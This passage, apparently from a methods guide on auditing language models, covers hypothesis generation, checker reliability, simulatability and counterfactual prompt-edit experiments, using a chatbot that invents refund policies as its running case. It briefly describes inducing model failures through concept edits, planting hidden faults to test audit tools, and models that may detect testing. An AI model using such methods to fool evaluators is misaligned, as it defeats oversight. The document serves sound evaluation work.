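A hypothesis that a model could have guessed may still have come from the data. One way to check is to alter the data and see whether the hypotheses change. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's hypotheses were about as accurate without examples as with them. They also gave it examples with the labels swapped. If GPT-4o had followed the swapped labels, it would have written roughly the opposite rules, and their accuracy should have fallen from about 69% to about 31%. Instead, it fell to 65% or 67%, depending on how the examples were presented.

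In one of that study's five tasks, which was very close to an audit, GPT-4o had to describe when it would itself hallucinate objects in a picture. With simple prompting, its best hypothesis was 63.7% accurate without examples and 63.8% with them. Data did help it choose between hypotheses. When it could revise its hypotheses after learning how accurate they had been, the average accuracy across the five tasks rose to about 70%, with or without examples.

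GPT-4o is an old model, and people have written a lot about subjects like fake hotel reviews. Yang and Shi provide a newer test. They used public tables that list the results for every network design in a collection, so they could check every claim exactly. Without reading any data, the models made claims that were true 69% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% to 14% for claims picked at random. Much of this accuracy evidently came from prior knowledge or memory of the tables.

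The models then designed 100 small experiments and read the results before making their claims. GPT-6 Astra's claims were 2.6 times as likely to be true with the real results as with shuffled ones on the first set of tables, and 1.6 times as likely on the second, so it clearly used the data. But on the first set, 50% of its claims were true, compared with 69% of the more predictable claims it had made without data. The experiments didn't help Claude Sonnet 5.5 on either set. On the first, the share of its claims that were true fell from 79% to 45%, apparently because it relied on results from unrepresentative designs.

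Since models differ this much, the company should test its own proposer by shuffling the failure labels in the discovery set. If the proposer still writes that the bot invents refund policies, that hypothesis probably came from general knowledge rather than the data.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more drastic test: make a model forget a known result and anything that leads directly to it, then see whether the model can work out the result again. However, the model trained to forget Harry Potter also became vaguer and less accurate on other subjects. If a proposer failed this test, the company couldn't be sure whether the proposer had relied on memory before or had become worse at reasoning.

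### The price of novelty

Asking a proposer for new ideas makes it wrong more often. Jansen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write laws that aimed to be either accurate or novel, either from memory or with the help of research papers. They looked for tests of each law's predictions in papers published over the following six months. The table also shows how often a judge model classified a law as describing an effect not found in the retrieved papers.

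| Aim and source | Described a new effect | Had at least one test in later papers | Tested predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from memory | 69% | 45% | 88% |
| Accuracy, with papers | 36% | 51% | 90% |
| Novelty, from memory | 99% | 4% | 34% |
| Novelty, with papers | 90% | 16% | 61% |

The 34% comes from only 34 laws, because no later paper tested the other 765, which may also be true. Journals also publish fewer negative results than positive ones, which probably makes all four figures in the last column too high. Still, the gap between the two aims is large, and reading papers narrowed it considerably. The proposer's confidence was a poor guide to the risk, since it estimated that 67% to 76% of the novel laws would be true.

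*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such a trade-off. Earlier work linked a model's tendency to hallucinate to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, this share also sets limits on how much the model can discover, and it derives an "exchange rate" between discovery and hallucination.

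Optimizing for novelty makes the trade-off worse. Yang and Shi had one model repeatedly revise a proposer's instructions to get higher marks for novelty and quality from a judge model. The revised instructions banned the two kinds of claim that were most often true, because experts would find them obvious. The judge's marks rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the proposer and the tables. This was a single optimization run, but an auditor who rewards a proposer for sounding original should expect a similar result.

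The proposer did better when instructed to draft 30 claims and then keep the 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. With Sonnet on one set of tables, this raised *R* by 1.77 per ten claims and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. The gain depended heavily on about ten recurring claims. When Yang and Shi applied the same selection rule to GPT's claims, it helped on one set of tables but not on the other.

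Wrong guesses are less of a problem for an auditor than for a scientist, because the auditor can test them by asking the bot more questions. A company that tests properly can therefore use an adventurous proposer. Suppose a cautious proposer writes 100 hypotheses, of which 90 are true, and an adventurous one writes 100, of which 34 are true. If every true hypothesis passes at a significance cut-off of 0.05, an average of 0.5 false hypotheses will also pass from the cautious list and about three from the adventurous one, or 9% of the adventurous hypotheses that pass.

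### New faults and serious ones

An auditor might object that novelty doesn't matter. A refund problem that staff have known about for a year still misleads customers, and it may do more harm than a newly discovered problem with gift cards. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hypothesis generators, similarly argues that a scientific hypothesis has to explain the data before its novelty matters. Confirming a familiar weakness can also be useful because a report of a fault in one model is little evidence of how often another model has it.

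A company doesn't need an expensive search to confirm familiar weaknesses in its chatbot. Suppose a tool reports 20 true hypotheses, 18 of which were already on a checklist of known weaknesses. The company could have tested those 18 directly, and the smaller correction for multiple comparisons would have given it a better chance of detecting small effects. Only the other two justify the cost of the search. If the tool finds only familiar faults, the company also can't tell whether the chatbot has no others or the tool can't find them.

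The company can test the tool by planting a fault that nobody would guess. For example, it could instruct a copy of the bot to invent a policy whenever a customer mentions a color, then see whether the tool finds the pattern. In *HypoBench*, Liu and colleagues planted rules in made-up data on subjects such as college admissions and shoe sales. The best model found 93.8% of the rules in the simplest cases, but the best result fell to 38.8% as the cases became harder. If a tool misses most planted faults, its failure to find anything new is weak evidence that there is nothing new to find.

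The company should therefore consider novelty when deciding whether to keep paying for the search, but choose what to fix first by how much harm each fault does and how often it occurs. It makes sense to test the checklist first, then search for what it doesn't explain. In the running example, refunds and deadlines leave about 30% of what the predictor detects unexplained, and a search that controls for both is more likely to find something new to the company.

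## Checking that people understand a hypothesis and can use it

So far, only a language model has applied the deadline hypothesis to the validation questions. Before the company trains support staff to watch for deadlines, it should find out whether people understand the hypothesis and can use it. That takes three tests, and a hypothesis can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Procedure | Measure |
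|---|---|---|
| Do readers find the same pattern? | Several people see the same failures and sound answers, and each writes a sentence | Share of pairs of readers whose sentences mean the same thing |
| Do readers apply the sentence in the same way? | Several people mark the same new questions | Agreement beyond chance |
| Does the sentence help people predict the bot? | People with and without the sentence guess where the bot failed | Difference in accuracy |

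### Whether readers find the same pattern

Ludwig and Mullainathan trusted "well-groomed" partly because strangers kept naming it independently. The company can likewise show ten people the same 20 failures and 20 sound answers and ask them to write down how the two sets differ. Two other people, who don't know the company's own hypothesis, can then group those descriptions by meaning.

People who look at the same model failures often describe them differently. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an image model that sometimes failed to detect objects such as giraffes and airplanes. Two algorithms produced 40 groups of similar photographs on which the model did badly. Three computer science students looked at each group, 20 photographs at a time, and described where the model seemed to fail. All three descriptions matched for only 25%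 of the groups, and all three differed for 30%. On average, two students agreed on about 40% of the groups.

The researchers then found new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these photographs than on others of the same object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for descriptions based on the better algorithm's groups and 35% for those based on randomly chosen mistakes.

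How well a description fitted its group didn't predict whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were right 60% of the time, about the same as the rest. The algorithms are designed to find mistakes, so a group might contain all the snowy photographs the model got wrong and few of those it got right. "The model fails in snow" would then fit the group perfectly, but it would be false if the model got most snowy photographs right.

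Disagreement between readers doesn't make a hypothesis false either. If one reader writes about deadlines and another about refunds, both may be right, and the company should test both hypotheses. But it can't cite agreement between the readers as evidence that the pattern came from the answers.

### Whether readers apply it in the same way

Suppose two readers each mark 12 of 1,000 questions as being about gift cards, but only 2 of these are the same questions. They still agree on 98% of the 1,000, because neither of them marked the other 978. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

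*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each marked as many questions as they actually did, but at random. Here it is 97.6%, so *κ* is only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reader marked 150 questions for deadlines, 100 of them the same, they would agree on 90% of the questions, but *κ* would be 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of readers, ratings on a scale and skipped questions.

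These corrections can make good agreement figures look weaker. In the study by Pope and colleagues, two researchers judged whether hypotheses named a planted persona. They agreed 77% of the time, which corresponds to a *κ* of 0.55. In *C²R* (2026), three people used written descriptions of autoencoder features to predict which texts would activate the features. Their predictions matched a language model's 97.3% of the time, but the scores the descriptions received from the people and from the model had a correlation of only 0.74.

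The company should read the questions on which its readers disagreed. If they disagreed about whether "I'm flying soon" gives a deadline, the company could define a deadline as a stated date, time or number of days. It then needs to test the new wording with new readers and check again that the hypothesis predicts failures.

Readers also have to mark the questions before they see anyone else's marks, including a model's. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI agents that suggested prompts, flagged failures and drafted reports. The agents raised the average success rate of the students' attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. But when the AI flagged a failure, the students' choice of category matched the AI's 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. One student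 said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The AI had flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, but the study counted only 51 as successful attacks, so many of the flags were probably mistaken or trivial. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of what the students would have decided on their own.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging made Ludwig and Mullainathan's noisy grooming ratings usable. To see why, think of each rating as a judgment that all raters share plus noise that is peculiar to one rater. If two raters correlate at *r*, the shared part accounts for a share *r* of the variation in a single rating, and noise accounts for the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the noise by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

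*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

For grooming, with *r* = 0.14 and about 11 ratings per photograph, this is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.078), or about 0.64. Three ratings would give 0.33, and it would take 25 to reach 0.80.

A researcher can collect 11 ratings for every photograph, but someone deciding alone has only one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a single rater's ordering of two faces will match a very large crowd's only about 62% of the time, while the average of 11 raters will match it about 80% of the time.

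Suppose the company averages 11 ratings of how anxious each question sounds, and finds that its bot invents more policies when customers seem anxious. The finding may be correct, but an employee watching a live chat still can't reliably tell which customers count as anxious. The company could instead test something easier to see that tends to accompany anxiety, such as repeated messages.

Averaging removes only errors that differ between raters. If all 11 wrongly count store credit as "money back", the average will contain the same mistake. Running one language model 11 times has this problem too, because its errors are likely to repeat.

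### Whether it helps people predict the bot

Even if readers agree perfectly on which questions mention a deadline, they may be no better at predicting where the bot will fail. Researchers call the ability to predict a model's behavior from an explanation "simulatability". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where they see an explanation of one answer and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

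People have expectations about a model before they see a hypothesis, so the company needs a comparison group that doesn't get the hypothesis. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to predict how it will do on other questions. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people misjudge where it will succeed.

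A study could randomly divide 80 people into two groups, give one group the deadline hypothesis and the other a sentence that failed its test, then have everyone predict the bot's behavior on 50 unseen questions. The bot should fail on half of these questions, because accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. Each group would make 2,000 predictions, so the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more because some people predict better than others.

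The company shouldn't expect a large difference between the groups. Someone who followed the deadline hypothesis perfectly would be right on only about 61% of the balanced questions, which matches the rule's AUC. If the comparison group scored 50% and the group with the hypothesis scored 59%, the second group would have achieved most of the improvement possible from using the hypothesis.

The company should also ask how confident people are. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. When they also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The free-text comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated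 a rule that also applied to the follow-up. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to change a correct prediction.

Those explanations were about single answers, whereas a hypothesis describes where a model fails. Older studies of such descriptions had better results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found across three experiments that people were more accurate when working with an AI if they were told how it performed on particular kinds of cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) generated the descriptions automatically. An algorithm found regions of the data where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each region. Teaching people these rules could also make them more accurate.

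User studies are slow, so researchers often use a language model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a stand-in with the same architecture as the model it predicts. But models don't use explanations the way people do. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the accuracy of two model judges by about 15 and 31 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, a model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

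A language model standing in for a person may not need the explanation to predict another model's output. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on examples where half the classifier's outputs were wrong. A stand-in that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. With only the task description and the class names, stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed little. When the researchers hid the class names, the highest-scoring explanation was one that just revealed them.

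### Long sentences that predict well

Choosing hypotheses by how well they predict favors long ones. Suppose an altered model differs from the original in several unrelated ways, and a hypothesis that mentions only one of them has an AUC of 0.60. A hypothesis that mentions three could reach about 0.67, and one that mentions five could reach 0.71. Pope and colleagues explain that their test encourages long hypotheses because the checker can use any clue in the hypothesis to tell the models apart.

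A hypothesis that names several traits is harder for people to apply. If it describes answers as cautious, formal and full of lists, one reader may require all three traits and another may accept any one of them. Even if two readers agree on each trait 90% of the time, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time, assuming their disagreements are unrelated.

Splitting the sentence solves this but means testing needs more scored answers. According to a formula Pope and colleagues use for planning, a single hypothesis with an AUC of 0.67 needs about 70 scored answers for an 80% chance of passing at the 0.05 level, while one with an AUC of 0.60 needs about 200. Splitting also adds hypotheses to correct for. If an auditor splits ten sentences into 30 parts, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off for the smallest p-value, with a 10% target, falls from 0.01 to 0.0033.

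Pope and colleagues have a language model summarize the validated hypotheses as separate themes, which are much easier to read. But the researchers leave statistical tests of the themes to future work, so the evidence for the hypotheses behind a theme doesn't automatically apply to the theme itself.

An auditor who only wants to detect the altered model can keep the long sentence. If people have to use the result, the auditor should test the short parts separately and choose the one that helps readers predict most accurately. Readers' accuracy also reflects clarity, because a sentence that people can't apply won't improve their predictions.

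### When models share a meaning that people don't

If the proposer and the checker are both language models, a hypothesis can pass every test on unseen answers while meaning something different to people. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found such a meaning by accident. They taught Google's Gemma model a made-up word that caused it to answer in a single sentence, then asked it for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, another Google model, had never learned the made-up word, but the same request shortened its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

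A proposer could therefore write that a model gives "lack answers", and a checker might correctly pick out the short answers. People would notice that this phrase is odd, but a familiar word like "transactional" would be more dangerous because they would think they understood it. Hewitt and colleagues studied instructions, not hypotheses, so nobody knows how often this happens in audits. A checker from another company may help, but in Poché and colleagues' study, three models from different companies still made the same prediction about 85% of the time.

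The company can look for the problem with a fairly small human sample. It picks 200 validation questions, 100 where the bot invented a policy and 100 where it didn't, and has three people mark each one for deadlines. Like the checker, they see only the question. The three people don't have to be the same for every question.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to compare the checker with these readers. Its program repeatedly resamples the questions, replaces one of the three human marks on each with the checker's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the checker passes if the results show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 questions are often enough. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the checker with each annotator in turn and requires it to win against at least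 half of them, but the same people have to label every question.

Models often fail the test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best instructions for each. The researchers recommend the test only when agreement among the people, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2. If the company's readers don't agree with one another, the sentence is unclear and there is no shared human meaning to compare the checker with. If they agree with one another but not with the checker, the checker is either making mistakes or using a different meaning. The test can't detect a misunderstanding that people and the model share.

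The same 200 questions can also be used to test whether the hypothesis predicts failure when people apply it. If the validation result was right, a majority of readers should find a deadline in about 35 of the 100 questions that the model failed and 14 of the 100 that it answered soundly. A test at the 0.05 level would detect a gap that size about 97% of the time. If the gap appears in the checker's marks but not in the readers', the checker has found something that predicts failure, but the hypothesis as worded doesn't tell people what it is. Someone should then read the questions that only the checker marked and try to write a better hypothesis.

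## Testing for cause by changing the prompt

A hypothesis can predict failures on unseen questions, remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and make sense to readers but still be wrong about the cause, as the deadline hypothesis was.

### How a deadline stood in for a refund

When the company split its validation questions by refunds and deadlines, deadlines seemed to double the failure rate on refund questions. But the checker had defined refund questions loosely, counting every customer who asked for money back, which gave 1,000 questions. Suppose staff reread the questions and count only customers who want to know whether they can have a refund. They drop 460 questions, mostly from people waiting for a refund that the company has already approved, and add 60 that the checker missed, such as "Can I still send this back on Friday?"

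| Validation questions | Total | Invented policy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, mentions a deadline | 300 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Refund, no deadline | 300 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Other subject, mentions a deadline | 150 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Other subject, no deadline | 2,250 | 57 | 2.5% |

With the better definition, deadlines make no difference. They predicted failure only because two thirds of the questions that mention a deadline are about refunds, compared with 12% of the rest.

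The old split was misleading because nearly all the questions staff dropped had no deadline, while all 60 they added had one. The dropped questions were easy and had lowered the failure rate for refunds without a deadline, and the added ones were hard and had raised the rate for other subjects with a deadline. The new refund rule alone has an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the old rule and deadlines together.

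Splitting the questions helps only if someone already suspects the real cause and can measure it. An experiment can rule out deadlines as the cause without that knowledge. The company can experiment on the bot itself, whereas the economists tested their altered faces on online participants instead of judges. The company sends the bot the same question twice, once as the customer wrote it and once as a counterfactual prompt with a deadline added.

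### Adding a deadline to 500 questions

The company randomly picks 500 validation questions that don't mention a deadline, adds a deadline to each ("I need to sort this out by Friday"), and collects new answers to both versions.

| | Fails with the deadline | Sound with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | 15 | 8 |
| **Sound without it** | 11 | 466 |

Failures rise from 23 to 26. If deadlines had caused the original gap, there would have been about 70.

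To see whether even this small rise is more than luck, the company can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 481 questions where the outcome stayed the same. If deadlines have no effect, each of the other 19 questions is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is therefore

2 × P(at least 11 heads in 19 tosses) ≈ 0.65

so a split at least this uneven would happen about two times in three by luck alone. The estimated effect is 0.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. If the company had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the margin would have been 2.7 points, because some questions are harder than others whether or not they mention a deadline.

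The experiment rules out a 9-point effect on the ordinary mix of questions. However, only about 60 of the 500 questions concern refunds, so it could miss an effect limited to those. The company should also add deadlines to all 300 refund questions that lack one. If deadlines doubled the failure rate on these questions, failures would rise from about 60 to 120, which would be easy to detect.

### Making a fair comparison

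A careful version of the experiment has five steps.

1. Change one feature of each prompt.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the answers compare the two versions, and discard pairs that differ in any other way.
3. Make a neutral edit of about the same size to another copy of the prompt.
4. Collect new answers to every version, and repeat this to see how much the answers vary by luck.
5. Compare versions of the same prompt with each other, as in McNemar's test.

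The bot also needs to answer the original prompt again. If the company picked questions that the bot had failed on and compared new answers to the edited versions with the old answers to the originals, some would improve by luck, and the company would wrongly attribute the improvement to the edit.

Editing a prompt to change one feature often changes others too. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated a search for features that sway language models' decisions about job, loan and university applications. One model proposed features and wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. A judge model then removed 42% of the proposed features because their edits had changed something else. In one of the effects that remained, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points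 more often, in a test on up to 2,500 applications. When its decision differed between the two versions, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its answers, so asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for the experiment.

A language model that edits prompts may also tidy them up. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects reward model scores. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o corrected the typos too. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. But the score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, which suggests that correcting the typos had raised it.

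Comparing the first rewrite with the second gave the right answer because both had clean spelling. Across the reviews, the estimated effect of an opening vowel stayed near zero no matter how many typos the researchers added. Their proof that this works assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature being tested. When testing deadlines, the company can avoid unwanted changes by having a program insert a fixed sentence and change nothing else.

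### Why a neutral edit is necessary

Even a clean edit changes the wording, and models can react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first result on its own is weak evidence of gender bias.

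The neutral edit has to be about as large as the real one. In another experiment, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers about whether patients could manage at home, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. If the company compared adding a sentence with correcting a comma, the sentence would look important regardless of its content.

Yang and colleagues then revisited an earlier study that had found models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests on two Llama models, using paraphrases of matching size as the baseline. Only five were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Comparing edits only with repeated runs of the same prompt was not strict enough. Of 24 combinations of model, edit and question, 14 showed more change than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more than paraphrasing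 did.

A method this strict might miss real effects, so the researchers tested it on two cases where they knew what to expect. When they swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87% of its answers, far more than after paraphrasing. They also swapped the gender in short biographies of professors and nurses. This flipped a Qwen model's guess at the profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing the person to a woman consistently shifted the odds towards "nurse".

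There may be a small effect even when a result doesn't beat the baseline. The medical advice tests used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. The most sensitive measures need the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. A support bot writes free text, so the company would have to estimate its failure probabilities by running each version of the prompt several times.

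For the deadline test, the company could add "I hope you're having a good week" to a third copy of each question. If that also changes the outcome on about 19 of the 500 questions, even the few changes seen in the deadline test had nothing to do with deadlines.

### Investigating one strange answer at a time

*Would this change your answer?* describes an automated system that starts from one prompt and tries many changes, whereas the support-bot experiment makes the same change to many prompts. The system's main evaluation used 4,714 prompts, mostly real conversations from WildChat. The target model answered each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behavior that appeared in at least 30% of the answers. For each case, Opus then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers each time. Another model counted how often the behavior occurred,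 using a yes-or-no question fixed in advance. An investigation cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the target model.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The table shows how often Gemma made this mistake after different edits to the prompt.

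| Edit | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The names caused Gemma's mistake, mostly when both were present. The other edits test rival explanations. For instance, the rest of the script can't be the cause, since the mistake was just as common without it. With 30 answers per edit, though, the fall from 87% to 73% could easily be due to chance.

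In another case, the smaller model Qwen3-8B had to choose shows from a list and picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers. It wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from first to last on the list, the model picked it only 4 times.

The researchers also used these experiments to test whether an edit's effect could be predicted without running it. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed it by at most 15. On 1,294 such edits for Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. With access to one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder, its AUC was between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior,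 but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

Training a model on the results worked better. In one test, users asked Qwen3-8B who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and added their own opinion. Before training, the model always said that its verdict would change without the opinion. After training on results from other experiments, it said so in 82% of the cases where the verdict would have changed and in 9% of those where it wouldn't. A different model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behavior about as well, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. The company has little need for such predictions, because it can run the edited prompt and see whether the answer changes.

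This design would need changes to suit the support bot. If the bot fails on a refund question 20% of the time, 30 answers will contain about six failures, and an edit that halves the rate will leave about three, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The company needs either several hundred answers to one question or, better, a few answers each to several hundred questions. The second option also shows whether the cause applies beyond a single prompt, which the experiments on Gemma's script can't show.

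### Learning which edits work across prompts

If an auditor has no particular cause in mind, a language model can propose the changes, as in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each change, called an atomic concept edit, adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt. For example, in a prompt about a man playing frisbee with his son, replacing "man" with "woman" also changes "his son" to "her son" so that the sentence still makes sense.

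The target model responds to each edited prompt, and an automatic rater checks whether the response has the property being studied, such as a wrong answer to a math problem. Another model summarizes the results in a list of which strategies work and which don't, which the researchers call a constitution. They score the list by how accurately a model that reads it can predict the rating for other edits, then use the wrong predictions to revise it.

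The final test checks whether the list helps someone produce the behavior on new prompts. The table shows how often a sequence of up to four edits succeeded, for five of the 14 combinations of model and task.

| Target model and goal | Success without the list | Success with the list | Accuracy of predictions from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, wrong math answer | 13% | 62% | 76% |
| o4-mini, wrong math answer | 10% | 87% | 69% |
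| Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong math answer | 23% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5, answer under 50 words | 33% | 86% | 96% |
| GPT-Image, image that doesn't match the prompt | 91% | 99% | 91% |

The average increase across all 14 was 186%, nearly a tripling. This is good evidence that the lists contain information about what changes the models' behavior, because a list of coincidences wouldn't help on new prompts. It is weaker evidence for any single strategy, because the tests included no neutral edit of equal size for comparison. Adding an exponent to a math problem makes it harder, so an increase in mistakes is little evidence of a peculiar weakness. The math test also used only 30 starting problems.

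Kalibhat and colleagues conclude from the lists that irrelevant extra variables confuse GPT-5 but leave o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models largely unaffected. An auditor should treat this as a hypothesis and test it by adding the same irrelevant variable to the same problems for all four models. The researchers also assume that the rater is reliable, so some strategies on the lists may cause errors in the rater's judgments rather than in the target model's answers.

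The support-bot company could use this method on its refund questions. The bot gives sound answers to 80% of them, and edits such as removing the purchase date or naming a different product might show how the other 20% differ.

### Features that resist editing

Unlike adding a deadline, removing a refund request is hard to do without changing something else. If the company changes "Can I get a refund on this lamp?" to "Can I get a spare bulb for this lamp?", it also changes the correct answer and the handbook page the bot needs. If failures then fell, the company would know that something about refund questions matters, but not what.

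Yang and colleagues point out that every edit has this problem to some degree, because there are many ways to put a feature into words. "By Friday" and "before my flight" both add a deadline, but only the second mentions travel. The company can use several versions and check that they give similar results. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for gender, changing pronouns in some edits and a first name in others. They also found that one model favored job applicants who spoke Spanish, and a further experiment suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language.

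Sometimes a more specific cause is easier to isolate. If the company suspects that its bot invents refund policies because it can't find the right page, it can keep the customer's question the same and paste the page into the bot's instructions. If the failure rate then drops from 20% to 3%, and pasting in an unrelated page of the same length leaves it at 20%, the missing page is probably the main cause.

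Edits can also produce prompts that no customer would write. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, one edit gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia. Such a person could exist, but a model might react to the unusual combination rather than to the religion. Similarly, "What are your opening hours? I need to sort this out by Friday" sounds odd, and a bot may behave differently when a question looks like a test. The company can mix edited questions with real ones, ask people to pick out the edited ones, and drop those they spot easily. It should also run the experiment in reverse by removing deadlines from real customer questions that include them. If neither adding nor removing a deadline makes a difference, awkward wording is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

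### When prediction is enough

Some decisions don't require knowing the cause. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a rain dance with an umbrella. A rain dance is worthwhile only if it causes rain, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether rain is likely. Their real example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful and helps only patients who live long enough to recover. About 4% of the patients in their data died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth that an algorithm had rated most at risk, 24% did. A doctor can use that prediction without knowing why those patients were likely to die.

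To send risky questions to a human, we only need to predict when the model will invent a policy, without knowing the cause. The deadline rule can therefore still help, even though deadlines cause none of the invented policies. The new refund rule is better. It catches 67% of the invented policies by sending 20% of questions to staff, while the deadline rule catches 35% by sending 15%.

A rule that relies on a stand-in can stop working when customers start asking different questions. Suppose many people ask in December whether a gift will arrive by Christmas, so that 900 of the 2,400 questions on other subjects mention a deadline, up from 150. If the bot's failure rates within each group stay the same, the deadline rule will send 40% of all questions to staff and catch only 44% of the failures, hardly better than choosing questions at random. The refund rule will still catch about two thirds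 of the failures by sending 20% of the questions. A company that uses a predictive rule should keep labelling a random sample of answers, including ones the rule didn't flag, to check whether the rule still works.

The validation data and the edited prompts both suggest that retraining the bot to stay calm under time pressure would not change how often it invents refund policies.

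## What an audit needs beyond these tests

The support-bot company had an easy case. Its bot invented a policy in 6% of its answers and didn't change during the audit, and the company could question it as often as it liked. Ludwig and Mullainathan's judges were also easy to study. They jailed 23% of defendants, and they made their decisions before the study, so they couldn't react to it. Someone auditing a leading AI model may be looking for a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers. The model may detect that it is being tested, its developer may replace it within months, and the developer controls the auditor's access to it.

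### How many prompts a rare failure takes

Suppose that once in 10,000 answers, the support bot also gives a customer someone else's home address. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of seeing no such answer in *n* unrelated prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

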